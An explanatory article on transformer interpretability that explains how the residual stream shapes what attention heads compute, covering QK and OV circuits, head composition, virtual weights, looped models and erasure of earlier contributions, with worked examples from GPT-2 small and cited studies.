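# How the Residual Stream Determines What Attention Heads Compute

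## Transformers, the residual stream and attention heads

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, passes them through a stack of layers, and uses the last vector to predict the next word. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that carry information from one position in the text to another, and a large model can have thousands of them. Training sets the weights of every head. These weights then stay the same for every text the model processes, but what a head does with them can differ a great deal from text to text.

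The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*) found a few heads in the late layers that help to produce this word. These heads attend to (draw information from) the name that occurs only once, and they put 0.59 of their attention on it on average over many sentences of this type. If the second "John" is replaced with "Mary", the name that occurs once is "John", so the same heads should draw mostly on "John". The weights and the last word, "to", are the same in both cases, so the difference must reach the heads through their input.

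Google's *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) gives an older and better-known example of the same effect. It plots one of eight heads in a translation model and shows that the head's attention at the word "it" shifts between "animal" and "street", depending on which noun the pronoun refers to. The head is in a part of the model that processes the whole sentence at once, so words after "it" can affect the result. GPT-type models work from left to right. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses a similar sentence about a chicken and a road to point out that such a model cannot yet know at "it" which noun the pronoun refers to, because the deciding word ("tired" or "wide") comes later. The sentence about Mary and John avoids this problem because everything the model needs comes before the gap.

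### From text to prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2). The sentence about Mary and John becomes fourteen tokens, counting the comma. The model then replaces each token with a learned vector, its embedding, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small (*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, 2026). GPT-2 adds a second learned vector for the token's position, so "John" in fourth place starts with a different vector from "John" in tenth.

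These fourteen vectors go through twelve layers, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part consists of twelve heads. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to the resulting numbers (the "neurons"), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 768 numbers. Jurafsky and Martin note that attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens. In a left-to-right model, it uses only the current position and earlier ones.

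After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at each position by an unembedding matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities computed from the vector at the fourteenth position are the model's prediction for the fifteenth token. Over 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the correct name a mean probability of 49% and ranked it above the other name 99.3% of the time.

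### The residual stream as a running sum

Researchers call the vector at a given position the residual stream. The important fact about it is that a layer never replaces it. A layer only adds to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update in two steps, which in slightly simplified notation are

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}_i^{\,l,h}, \qquad x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{\,l}\!\left(x_i^{\text{mid}}\right)$$

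Here $x_i^{\,l}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $\text{head}_i^{\,l,h}$ is the vector that head $h$ in layer $l$ writes at position $i$. Since the update applies at every layer, the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs at that position. This sum is the upstream content available to a head.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing and all the layers communicate through it. A head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote. The product of the two heads' matrices acts as "virtual weights" between them. The plain sum is a design choice, and some newer models depart from it. *ARLoop* (2026), for instance, describes a model with an extra attention step over depth, which draws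 on the embedding and the three most recent blocks of the stream.

Current models normalise the residual stream before heads and MLPs read it. Layer normalisation, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Many newer models use a variant that skips the subtraction. Elhage and colleagues observe that every step except the division is a fixed operation that can be folded into the weights that come next. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so if some layer writes a very large vector in any direction, everything else in the stream reaches the next head at a smaller scale. In the equations below, $x$ stands for the stream after normalisation.

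### What one head computes

A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The first three each turn a stream vector into a much shorter one, of 64 numbers in GPT-2 small:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query $q_i$ comes from the position that receives information (the destination). The key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ come from a position that may supply it (the source). To find out how well a source matches, the head takes the dot product of query and key and divides by the square root of their length, which keeps the numbers in a range where training works well. This gives the attention score:

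$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$$

The second form leaves out queries and keys. It is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of two vectors when the other is fixed. So if an earlier layer adds a vector $u$ to the stream at the source, the score changes by exactly $x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, u / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, ignoring any change in normalisation. Anything an earlier layer adds at the destination changes the score in the same way.

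Softmax then converts the scores for one destination into the attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum runs only up to position $i$, so later tokens get no weight. With two sources whose scores are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A source can therefore lose attention because another source's score has risen, even if its own score hasn't changed.

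Since the weights must sum to one, a head in this standard design has to attend somewhere even when nothing in the text matches. Elhage and colleagues report that heads sometimes then use certain tokens as a resting position, where the value vector is small and the head moves very little information. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a more direct solution, an extra learned term in the denominator of each head's softmax that lets the head attend to no token at all.

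In the last two steps the head adds up the value vectors according to the pattern, and the output matrix turns the result back into a vector as wide as the stream:

$$\text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

These equations leave out a few details, the most important of which is position. GPT-2 adds position information to the stream at the start. The gpt-oss models instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

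All the heads of a layer run in parallel on the same input. Standard descriptions make this a little hard to see, because they join the heads' result vectors $r^1, r^2, \dots$ (the weighted sums of values) end to end and multiply the long vector by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and get

$$\left[\,W_O^{1},\, W_O^{2},\, \dots\,\right] \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

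which is the sum of separate outputs in the update equation above. No head in a layer has access to what the others in that layer are doing. One head can affect another only from an earlier layer, through the stream. The weights themselves are less separate in many recent models, where groups of heads share key and value matrices to save memory. In gpt-oss, 64 query heads per layer share 8 key-value heads. Their outputs still add up in the same way.

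### Where a head attends and what it writes

If we put $v_j = W_V x_j$ into the output equation, the value matrix and the output matrix merge as well:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The four matrices act in two pairs. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. Elhage and colleagues justify the split with a thought experiment. If we record every attention pattern in one run of an attention-only model, then hold those patterns fixed in a second run, the output is a linear function of the input tokens, leaving normalisation aside. The only non-linear part of a head is therefore the computation of where to attend.

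The split also has a drawback, which Elhage and colleagues found in small one-layer models. The destination and source tokens together determine the strength of the attention, but the destination does not otherwise affect the content that moves. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in", and of "bay" after "keep … at". The OV circuit has access only to the source token, "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay". The QK circuit controls only how strongly "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The head must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers call this a bug and report seeing it often.

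The two sentences about Mary and John are identical up to the comma. Because the model works from left to right, the streams at the first "Mary" and the first "John" are the same in both sentences at every layer, and so are the keys and values that any head computes there. The final token is "to" in the fourteenth place both times, so its embedding is also the same. The ratio between a head's attention to the first "Mary" and its attention to the first "John" depends only on the difference between their scores, and only the query at "to" can make those scores differ between the sentences. The difference must therefore come from what earlier layers have written into the stream at "to". Wang and colleagues traced much of it to four heads in layers 7 and 8. This is an instance of composition, in which a later head uses what an earlier component wrote.

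### Features, and how much of the stream a head can read

Nothing in the architecture makes each of the 768 numbers in the stream stand for something in particular. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions rather than in individual numbers. A feature is a direction in the stream that stands for some property of the text, such as "this token is a person's name", and it is active only on some inputs.

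A model probably needs far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. According to the feature superposition hypothesis, it fits them in by using directions that are not quite at right angles. This works tolerably well if few features are active at once, though they interfere with each other somewhat. Later researchers have demonstrated the effect in toy models, but Elhage and colleagues also mention competing theories in a 2023 update to their article.

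A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network used to pull such features apart. It learns to approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both errors in the approximation and the use of too many directions at once. A given direction may not match anything the model uses. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists SAE features, whole heads and single neurons among the units into which researchers now divide a model.

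The size of a head limits how much of all this it can use. Elhage and colleagues put the typical width of a head at between a tenth and a hundredth of the width of the stream. Some examples:

| Model | Stream width | Query heads per layer | Head width | Head as share of stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer (2017) | 512 | 8 | 64 | 1/8 |
| GPT-2 small (2019) | 768 | 12 | 64 | 1/12 |
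| ARLoop 1.2B (2026) | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 1/16 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 2,880 | 64 | 64 | 1/45 |

In GPT-2 small, each head's $W_Q$ maps the 768-dimensional residual stream to a 64-dimensional query. At least 704 independent directions in the stream at the destination therefore have no effect on the query, apart from their influence on the normalisation. Keys and values likewise each depend on their own subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Even if the three subspaces do not overlap, a head reads at most 192 of the 768 dimensions, and it writes to at most 64.

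A head that reads from a small subspace can still pick up many features. In GPT-2 small, a random direction in the residual stream keeps on average a twelfth of its squared length when projected onto a 64-dimensional subspace, so it would reach the head in weakened form. If the stream holds thousands of features in superposition, faint traces of many of them can enter every query and key.

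## What is fixed in a head and what depends on its input

The same heads in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" in one sentence and to "John" in another. Whether they do the same thing in both sentences depends on what "head" means: a set of weights, a function, or a role.

The weights are the four matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, together with their place in the model. Their place determines which components write to the stream before the head reads it and which read the stream afterwards. The matrices compute the input-output map, which takes the stream vectors at the current and earlier positions and returns the vector that the head writes. Two heads with different weights can have the same map. For example, doubling every number in $W_V$ and halving every number in $W_O$ leaves the output unchanged.

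A head's role, such as "copies the name that occurs once", describes what the head does for the model on a particular set of inputs, and the description is incomplete unless it states those inputs. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) label heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by their role on the prompt being studied. They generally do not expect a head to have only that role across a broader range of texts.

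### The argument in steps

The weights and the map stay the same from text to text, but the role can change. The reasoning runs as follows.

1. A head's weights do not change while the model processes text.
2. Given the weights, the head's output at a position depends only on the stream vectors at that position and earlier ones.
3. Above the first layer, those vectors depend on the surrounding text, because earlier heads have added information from other positions.
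4. So the same head at the same token can write different vectors, and have different roles, in different texts.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out a restriction on the second premise. A head in layer 3 reads earlier positions as they stand at layer 3. Later layers may add something useful at those positions, but the head can't access it and may have to compute it again.

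The premises show only that a head can behave differently in different contexts. For it to do so in practice, the context must change the residual stream in a direction that the head's matrices pick up, and by enough to matter after softmax. Whether this happens varies from head to head, and only measurement can settle it.

### A worked example

An invented head makes the steps concrete. Suppose it operates at "to" and has only two sources, "Mary" and "John". Its QK circuit gives a source a score of 4 if the stream at "to" contains a direction that stands for "looking for a name" and the stream at the source contains a certain marker direction. Otherwise the score is 0. The OV circuit copies names and nothing else. Softmax then gives these weights:

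| What earlier layers have written | Score, Mary | Score, John | Weight, Mary | Weight, John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query signal, marker on Mary | 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Query signal, marker on John | 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Query signal, no marker | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Marker on either name, no query signal | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Query signal, half-strength marker on Mary | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

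In the first row, for example, Mary's weight is $e^4/(e^4+e^0) = 54.6/55.6 \approx 0.98$. The tokens and the head's matrices are the same in every row. The rows differ only in whether, where, and how strongly earlier layers have written the two directions.

Because the score is bilinear, halving the marker's strength halves the score, but the attention on Mary falls only from 0.98 to 0.88. If the query signal is also at half strength, the score drops to 1 and the attention to 0.73. In the rows with equal weights, the head adds both names equally, so it favours neither. Someone who had only seen texts with the marker on Mary might well describe this head as copying "Mary".

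### First-layer heads

Heads in the first layer read only the token and, in models like GPT-2, its position, because no earlier layer has written to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues can therefore multiply the embedding matrix $W_E$ into the QK circuit of such a head to get $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$, a table with one score for every pair of tokens (leaving position aside). A second table gives the effect of each source token on the prediction when the head attends to it. Each table has about 2.5 billion entries. A table of token pairs is not enough for a head in the second layer, because its $W_{QK}$ acts on a stream that the first layer has changed.

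A first-layer head can still do different things at different tokens. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that partly specialise in words that the tokenizer splits when no space comes before them. At the fragment "R", such a head attends back to " Ralph" and raises the probability of "alph". But a first-layer head can't treat the same pair of tokens differently because of the rest of the text. It cannot give "Mary" a higher score for occurring only once, because the stream at "Mary" contains no information about how often the name occurs. If anything, a name that occurs twice would receive more attention in total, since each occurrence receives some.

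The same limit lies behind the "keep … in bay" error of one-layer models. Elhage and colleagues describe the strength of such a three-token pattern as a product,

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

where $a$ is the source ("keep"), $b$ the destination ("in" or "at") and $c$ the predicted word. Multiplying the strengths of the two correct phrases, "in mind" and "at bay", gives exactly the same number as multiplying the strengths of the two wrong ones, "in bay" and "at mind". So if both correct phrases are strong, the wrong ones cannot both be weak. A deeper model has a way out. Once a head has written at "in" that "keep" came earlier, an MLP or a later head can respond to the combination.

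### Position, the mask and competition

The second premise is not quite true of models with rotary position embeddings, in which the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T}\, R^{\,j-i}\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $R^{\,j-i}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions. It splits the query and key into pairs of numbers and turns each pair at its own speed. In the standard setting the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by roughly one radian per 10,000 tokens. As Kamath and colleagues note, this positional information is not in the residual stream.

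Some heads rely almost entirely on position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, examined Google's open model Gemma 7B and found a first-layer head that attends to the previous token regardless of its meaning. They show how to build such a head. Every position gets the same key, and the query is that key turned by one step, so that the rotation aligns it with the key at position $i-1$ and no other. They prove that a head without position encoding cannot do this, using a text with repeated tokens as the counterexample. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that, in two Pythia models and one Llama model, heads tend to attend more to the previous token when more of their rotary content distinguishes forward from backward (correlations of 0.42 to 0.53).

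Upstream content has little or no influence on where a purely positional head attends. It can still change what the head writes, because the head's values come from the residual stream. A previous-token head in a higher layer, for example, would pass on whatever earlier layers had written one position back. Other heads combine position with content. Barbero and colleagues describe one in Gemma that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, as at the "m" of "I'm", and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker.

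The causal mask, which keeps a head from attending to later tokens, is also independent of the stream. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) writes it as a term of $-\infty$ added to the score of every later position. At the first position, a head must give all its weight to that position, whatever the stream contains. If all scores are equal, each of $i$ visible positions gets weight $1/i$. The mask alone therefore provides some information about position. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof that a model without position encoding could in principle recover absolute positions this way. They doubt the proof's practical value because it relies on the universal approximation theorem, a result about what networks could compute in principle.

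The second premise therefore needs a small correction, because the output depends on the positions of the stream vectors as well as on the vectors themselves. The rotation and the mask follow the same rule in every text, so the map from vectors and positions to output is still fixed.

Positions compete in the softmax, which is consistent with the premise but can change attention weights a lot. In the example above, if a third name appears with its own full-strength marker, Mary's weight falls from 0.98 to about 0.50, although the streams at "Mary" and "to" are unchanged. Unmarked tokens also reduce the weight. In a fourteen-token sentence where the other thirteen positions all score 0, the marked name gets 0.81. Even in first-layer heads, where the score for a given pair of tokens is fixed, the attention weight varies with the other tokens present. Kamath and colleagues, whose method explains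 scores, list as a limitation that explaining one position's weight may require explaining why the head did not attend elsewhere.

### The same head at several depths

In an ordinary transformer, comparing two heads at different depths also means comparing two sets of weights. A looped transformer passes the stream through the same block of layers several times, so one head runs at several depths with identical weights. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) state in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* that anything the block does differently from one pass to the next must come from changes in the stream.

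Their image classifier applies a single block twelve times. It reaches 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.9% for a standard model with twelve separate blocks and ten times as many parameters. The researchers measured how often the heads' point of highest attention fell inside the labelled object. This rate peaked around the middle passes and then declined, while classification accuracy kept rising. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a similar shift in a recurrent vision-language model. In a counting example, the same layer gives the relevant part of the image a larger share of its attention in a later cycle.

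These attention maps do not show that the change in attention affects the result. *Beyond the Training Horizon*, which also studies looped models, treats its own maps as descriptive for that reason. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) intervened on the model instead. They trained a small model to follow a path through a graph and name the node eight steps from the start, using six passes through a two-layer block. They then froze the block and inserted a learned linear layer before a seventh pass. They intended one version of this layer to move the answer one step further along the path and another to move it two steps.

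On new graphs, the two versions reached their targets in 99.6% and 98.2% of cases. Without the linear layer, the seventh pass moved one step in 48.2% of cases. Because the linear layer acts on each token's vector separately, the frozen block had to combine the information across tokens to find the next node.

Wu and colleagues then used patching, which means replacing an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run. They put the attention patterns of a steered run into an unsteered one, which kept its own values. This raised one-step accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6% on average across three graph models. Putting unsteered patterns into a steered run lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. They repeated the test on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model that they had lightly fine-tuned to work out who holds a letter after a series of transfers. Patching in the steered patterns of sixteen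 selected heads gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 under full steering and none without steering. Attention patterns therefore account for part of the switch in computation in the graph models and almost all of it in Ouro. However, the linear layer is an artificial input, and these experiments do not measure how often ordinary text causes such a switch.

The best evidence on ordinary prompts suggests that large switches in a head's role are uncommon. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight models from four families. They used eight statistics to summarise where each head in the last layer of the looped block attends, then compared how much these statistics change from pass to pass with how much they differ between heads. On this scale, 0 means that a head's role is fixed and 1 means that it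 has no identity of its own. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.44, and the researchers conclude that heads keep their roles. About half of the movement was common to all heads, and its size closely followed the size of the change in the residual stream (correlations of 0.91 to 0.99).

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, prove a result that helps explain this stability. Let $A_t$ be a layer's attention pattern on pass $t$ and $X_t$ the matrix of stream vectors that it reads. Then

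$$\lVert A_t - A_{t-1} \rVert \;\le\; L\,\frac{2B\kappa}{\sqrt{d}}\,\lVert X_t - X_{t-1} \rVert$$

where $d$ is the head width, $B$ is an upper limit on the size of $X_t$, $\kappa$ measures the size of the query-key weights, and $L$ is a constant for softmax. If the stream stops changing, the attention pattern has to stop changing too. In three of the four models they studied, the stream settled quickly. Ouro-1.4B was the exception and kept drifting, though its patterns stayed similar over the first eight passes. It is also the model with the highest score, 0.44, in the comparison by Olszowiec and colleagues. The bound works in one direction only, since a large change in the stream may lie where the head doesn't read.

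How stable a head looks also depends on how finely one describes it. Olszowiec and colleagues ran a separate test on question-answering prompts that state the answer. In the last layer of Ouro-1.4B's block, attention from the final prompt token to the answer grew sixteenfold within two passes, to about twice what it would be if attention were spread evenly. Broad statistics about a head's attention can stay fairly steady while its attention to one decisive phrase changes a great deal. An average across heads can also hide a few that vary a lot. In *SpiralFormer* (2026), a looped model that processes text at a finer resolution on each loop, the large changes were concentrated in some heads, and which heads stood out depended on the measure.

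### Objections

The four steps above would hold for almost any component, since functions give different outputs for different inputs. A different output doesn't imply a new role, just as a calculator keeps the same role when someone types in new numbers. Experiments are needed to find out how much a given head varies and which upstream content is responsible. Gemma's previous-token head attends to the same relative position in text after text, and the heads of Rec-OLMo, the model that scored 0.02, hardly change from one pass to the next. The heads that copy "Mary" or "John" vary much more. Researchers who want to explain why a head's behaviour differs between inputs can search for the cause in the stream vectors that the head reads.

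Knowing what a head does in a particular model requires knowing which inputs reach it as well as its map. The map covers every possible set of stream vectors, and most of these never occur. If no earlier layer ever wrote the marker, the invented head would have the same map but would only ever average the two names. The worked example still partly supports the view that the map is a head's only real function and that roles are loose summaries of it. "Copies the marked name" covers every row in which the head favours a name, so "copies Mary" and "copies John" should not be counted as two roles.

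The map limits what those inputs can bring about. Wu and colleagues trained five matched pairs of graph models with different supervision of the intermediate passes, and found that this changed which steps the linear layer could induce. They conclude that steering selects among computations the block has already learned. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single head can still perform several functions, because its QK matrices develop to work on vectors that hold many features at once. If those functions are unrelated, the head is called polysemantic.

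The third objection, that a role also depends on which later layers read the output, is correct. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that write at "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt". This helps the model predict "Sally" after a second "Aunt" only because later induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, use it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints of heads that delete information by attending mainly to their own position and writing roughly the negative of what they read. Whether that helps the model depends on what the later layers would have done with the deleted content.

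The weights of those later layers are also fixed, so they can treat a head's output differently only because their inputs differ. The argument therefore still holds despite the objection, but a head's attention pattern and output are not enough to determine its role. In Ouro, for example, the output of the block's final layer goes back into its first layer on every pass but the last. On the last pass, it goes to the unembedding matrix, where the same vector would directly affect the prediction of the next word.

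## How earlier layers build what a head reads

Take a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, counting layers from 0 as researchers usually do. When it computes its query at "to", the vector it reads still contains the embedding of "to", but only as one term in a sum of 119. The others are the position embedding and the outputs, at that position, of 108 heads and nine MLPs in the layers below. Written out for a head in layer $L$, the sum is

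$$x_i^{<L} = e(t_i) + p_i + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}_i^{\,l,h} + \text{MLP}_i^{\,l}\right)$$

where $e(t_i)$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $p_i$ the position embedding. Only these two terms depend on nothing but the token and its place. Each head term can bring in information from other positions, and each MLP term is a new result computed from whatever has arrived so far.

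*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* describes six first-layer heads that attend to preceding tokens with a weight that decays over roughly 50 tokens. Their combined output is approximately a "bag of tokens", a record of which tokens occurred recently but not their order. A head in the next layer can therefore read information about the recent text at every position, including positions that hold a comma or "the".

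The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent. An MLP applies a non-linear function to the whole stream, so its output does not divide cleanly into separate parts due to each earlier head. Deleting one early term also changes many later terms.

### Virtual weights

A head multiplies this whole sum by its input matrices. Matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so the key (to take one of the three) is also a sum, with one part for each earlier component $c$:

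$$k_j = W_K\, x_j = \sum_{c} W_K\, c_j$$

Normalisation only sets a common scale for the parts. If $c$ is an earlier head, it wrote $W_O\, r_j$, where $r_j$ is its weighted sum of values. Its part of the later head's key is then

$$\left(W_K^{\text{later}}\, W_O^{\text{earlier}}\right) r_j$$

The product in brackets gives the virtual weights between the two heads, a 64-by-64 matrix in GPT-2 small. The model never stores this matrix, but the effect on the key is the same as if a connection with these weights ran directly from one head to the other, skipping the layers in between. Queries and values have their own virtual weights, and the next section covers how the three differ.

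An input matrix selects some contributions and filters out others. For example, suppose the stream has three dimensions, the key is a single number, and $W_K = (2, 0, 1)$.

| Earlier component | Vector it writes | Its part of the key |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| B | (0, 5, 0) | 0 |
| C | (1, 0, −2) | 0 |
| Sum in the stream | (2, 5, −2) | 2 |

B writes the largest vector, but along a dimension to which $W_K$ gives no weight. C writes in both dimensions that the head reads, but its contributions to the key cancel. Ignoring normalisation, the key would still be 2 without B and C. With normalisation, removing them would change how A's part is scaled.

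For real models, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computes how well every earlier component lines up with every later one. The measure extends a score that Elhage and colleagues used for pairs of heads. With $W$ as the matrix through which the earlier component writes and $R$ as the matrix through which the later one reads, it is

$$C = \frac{\lVert R\,W \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

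where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is 0 if the later component reads nothing that the earlier one can write. It reaches 1 only if one component writes along a single direction and the other reads along exactly that direction. For randomly oriented matrices the average of $C^2$ is $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream, so in GPT-2 small a typical chance value of $C$ is about 0.036.

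Across seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, 70 to 89% of head pairs have a coupling so strong or so weak that random matrices would rarely produce it. When the coupling is very weak, the later head reads little of what the earlier one writes. In Pythia, the very strong couplings appear within the first thousand training steps, and the very weak ones develop later.

A pair can differ reliably from chance and still matter little to the model's predictions. The map also shows only which channels the weights permit, so a strong coupling has no effect on a text where the earlier head writes almost nothing. Still, one check suggests that the map identifies working connections. A group of heads identified from the weights alone contains all five known induction heads and two of the three main heads that copy the name in the Mary-and-John sentences. When Wang ablated the group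 (removed its contribution), the model lost 94.7% of its ability to copy from context.

### Subspaces and limited room

A head writes to at most 64 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces, and a later head can read one without the other. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the token embeddings and the unembedding matrix also concentrate on a fairly small part of the stream, which leaves most dimensions free for layers to pass information to each other.

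However, the stream has too few dimensions for every contribution to have a direction of its own. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 25 × 4 = 100 neurons per stream dimension, and these have to communicate with another 100 per dimension in the later layers. If the stream had 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, that would be 76,800 neurons on each side. The attention heads need space in the stream as well.

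Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that models represent some features in subspaces of very few dimensions, which later layers read. They could predict known interactions between heads in different layers from the weight matrices alone. When many items in a prompt must share one of these subspaces, the model has trouble copying the right item. A head that works well on a short list may therefore fail on a long one because too many items share the subspace it reads.

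### How long a contribution lasts

A vector that a head adds to the residual stream in layer 0 is still part of the sum at the last layer unless another component adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion, mostly in the weights. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) followed an actual case through GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional stream.

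They measured how much of a component's output $b$ remains in the stream $a$ at a later point with the projection ratio

$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the stream contains the full amount of $b$ along its direction, and 0 means it contains none. The researchers ran the model on 300 random samples of its training text and found the clearest result for L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0). The ratio was near 0 before this head wrote, rose to about 1 afterwards, and stayed there until the end of layer 1. It then fell to 0.12 after the attention part of layer 2.

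Six of the eight heads in layer 2 caused the drop by writing in the opposite direction. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output, with an interquartile range of 70% to 113%. Values above 100% mean that these heads wrote more in the opposite direction than L0H2 had originally written.

To test whether these heads respond to L0H2 or always write the same vector, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from only the value inputs of the layer-2 heads. The ratio after layer 2's attention then stayed at 0.91, so the erasure depends mainly on the heads reading what they erase. The ratio still fell somewhat in later layers, which suggests that other components contribute to the erasure.

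Depth therefore also affects how much of L0H2's output a head can read. Heads in layer 1 can read it at full strength, but very little of it remains by layer 3.

The erasure also makes direct logit attribution, a common method, misleading. The method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which next tokens it favours, but L0H2's output doesn't reach the end of the model unchanged, as this calculation assumes. At every position in 30 text samples, Janiak and colleagues computed how much L0H2 and the erasing heads each appeared to favour one of the model's two most likely next tokens over the other. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the effect attributed to L0H2.

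The researchers then looked for cases where direct logit attribution would go badly wrong. They picked four tokens that L0H2's output happens to favour and wrote a prompt that each token would naturally continue. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution gives L0H2 part of the credit. But the credit stayed the same when they replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the sentence about the cupboard. For four other heads with high credit on these prompts, the same replacement changed the result substantially. The researchers recommend testing on prompts with different correct answers and also using patching.

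This is one head in one small model. A coarser measure for larger models is the cosine similarity between what a layer adds and the stream. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) interprets a value near zero as a new feature, a negative value as erasure and a positive value as the strengthening of an existing feature. It uses the depth where the average turns from negative to positive as a marker of how many layers a model uses effectively. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) applies the measure to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Comparing whole streams at neighbouring layers would be less informative, because their similarity is often close to 1. A negative value doesn't identify which earlier contribution a layer cancels, so these averages can't establish how common cases like L0H2 are.

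### A previous-token head that depends on earlier heads

Head L4H11 in GPT-2 small attends almost exclusively to the previous token. On average, the next most-attended distance gets only about 1% as much attention. The position embeddings seem to explain this pattern. They lie along a spiral, as *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* describes, so the head would only need to locate the neighbouring point on the curve.

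Two experiments from 2023 suggest that head L4H11 relies on information from attention in earlier layers rather than on each token's exact position embedding. The first replaced the position embeddings with averages over groups of ten, so ten tokens in a row had identical position information. L4H11's attention pattern barely changed. The second left the embeddings intact but stopped every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's pattern, although the head's own weights were unchanged.

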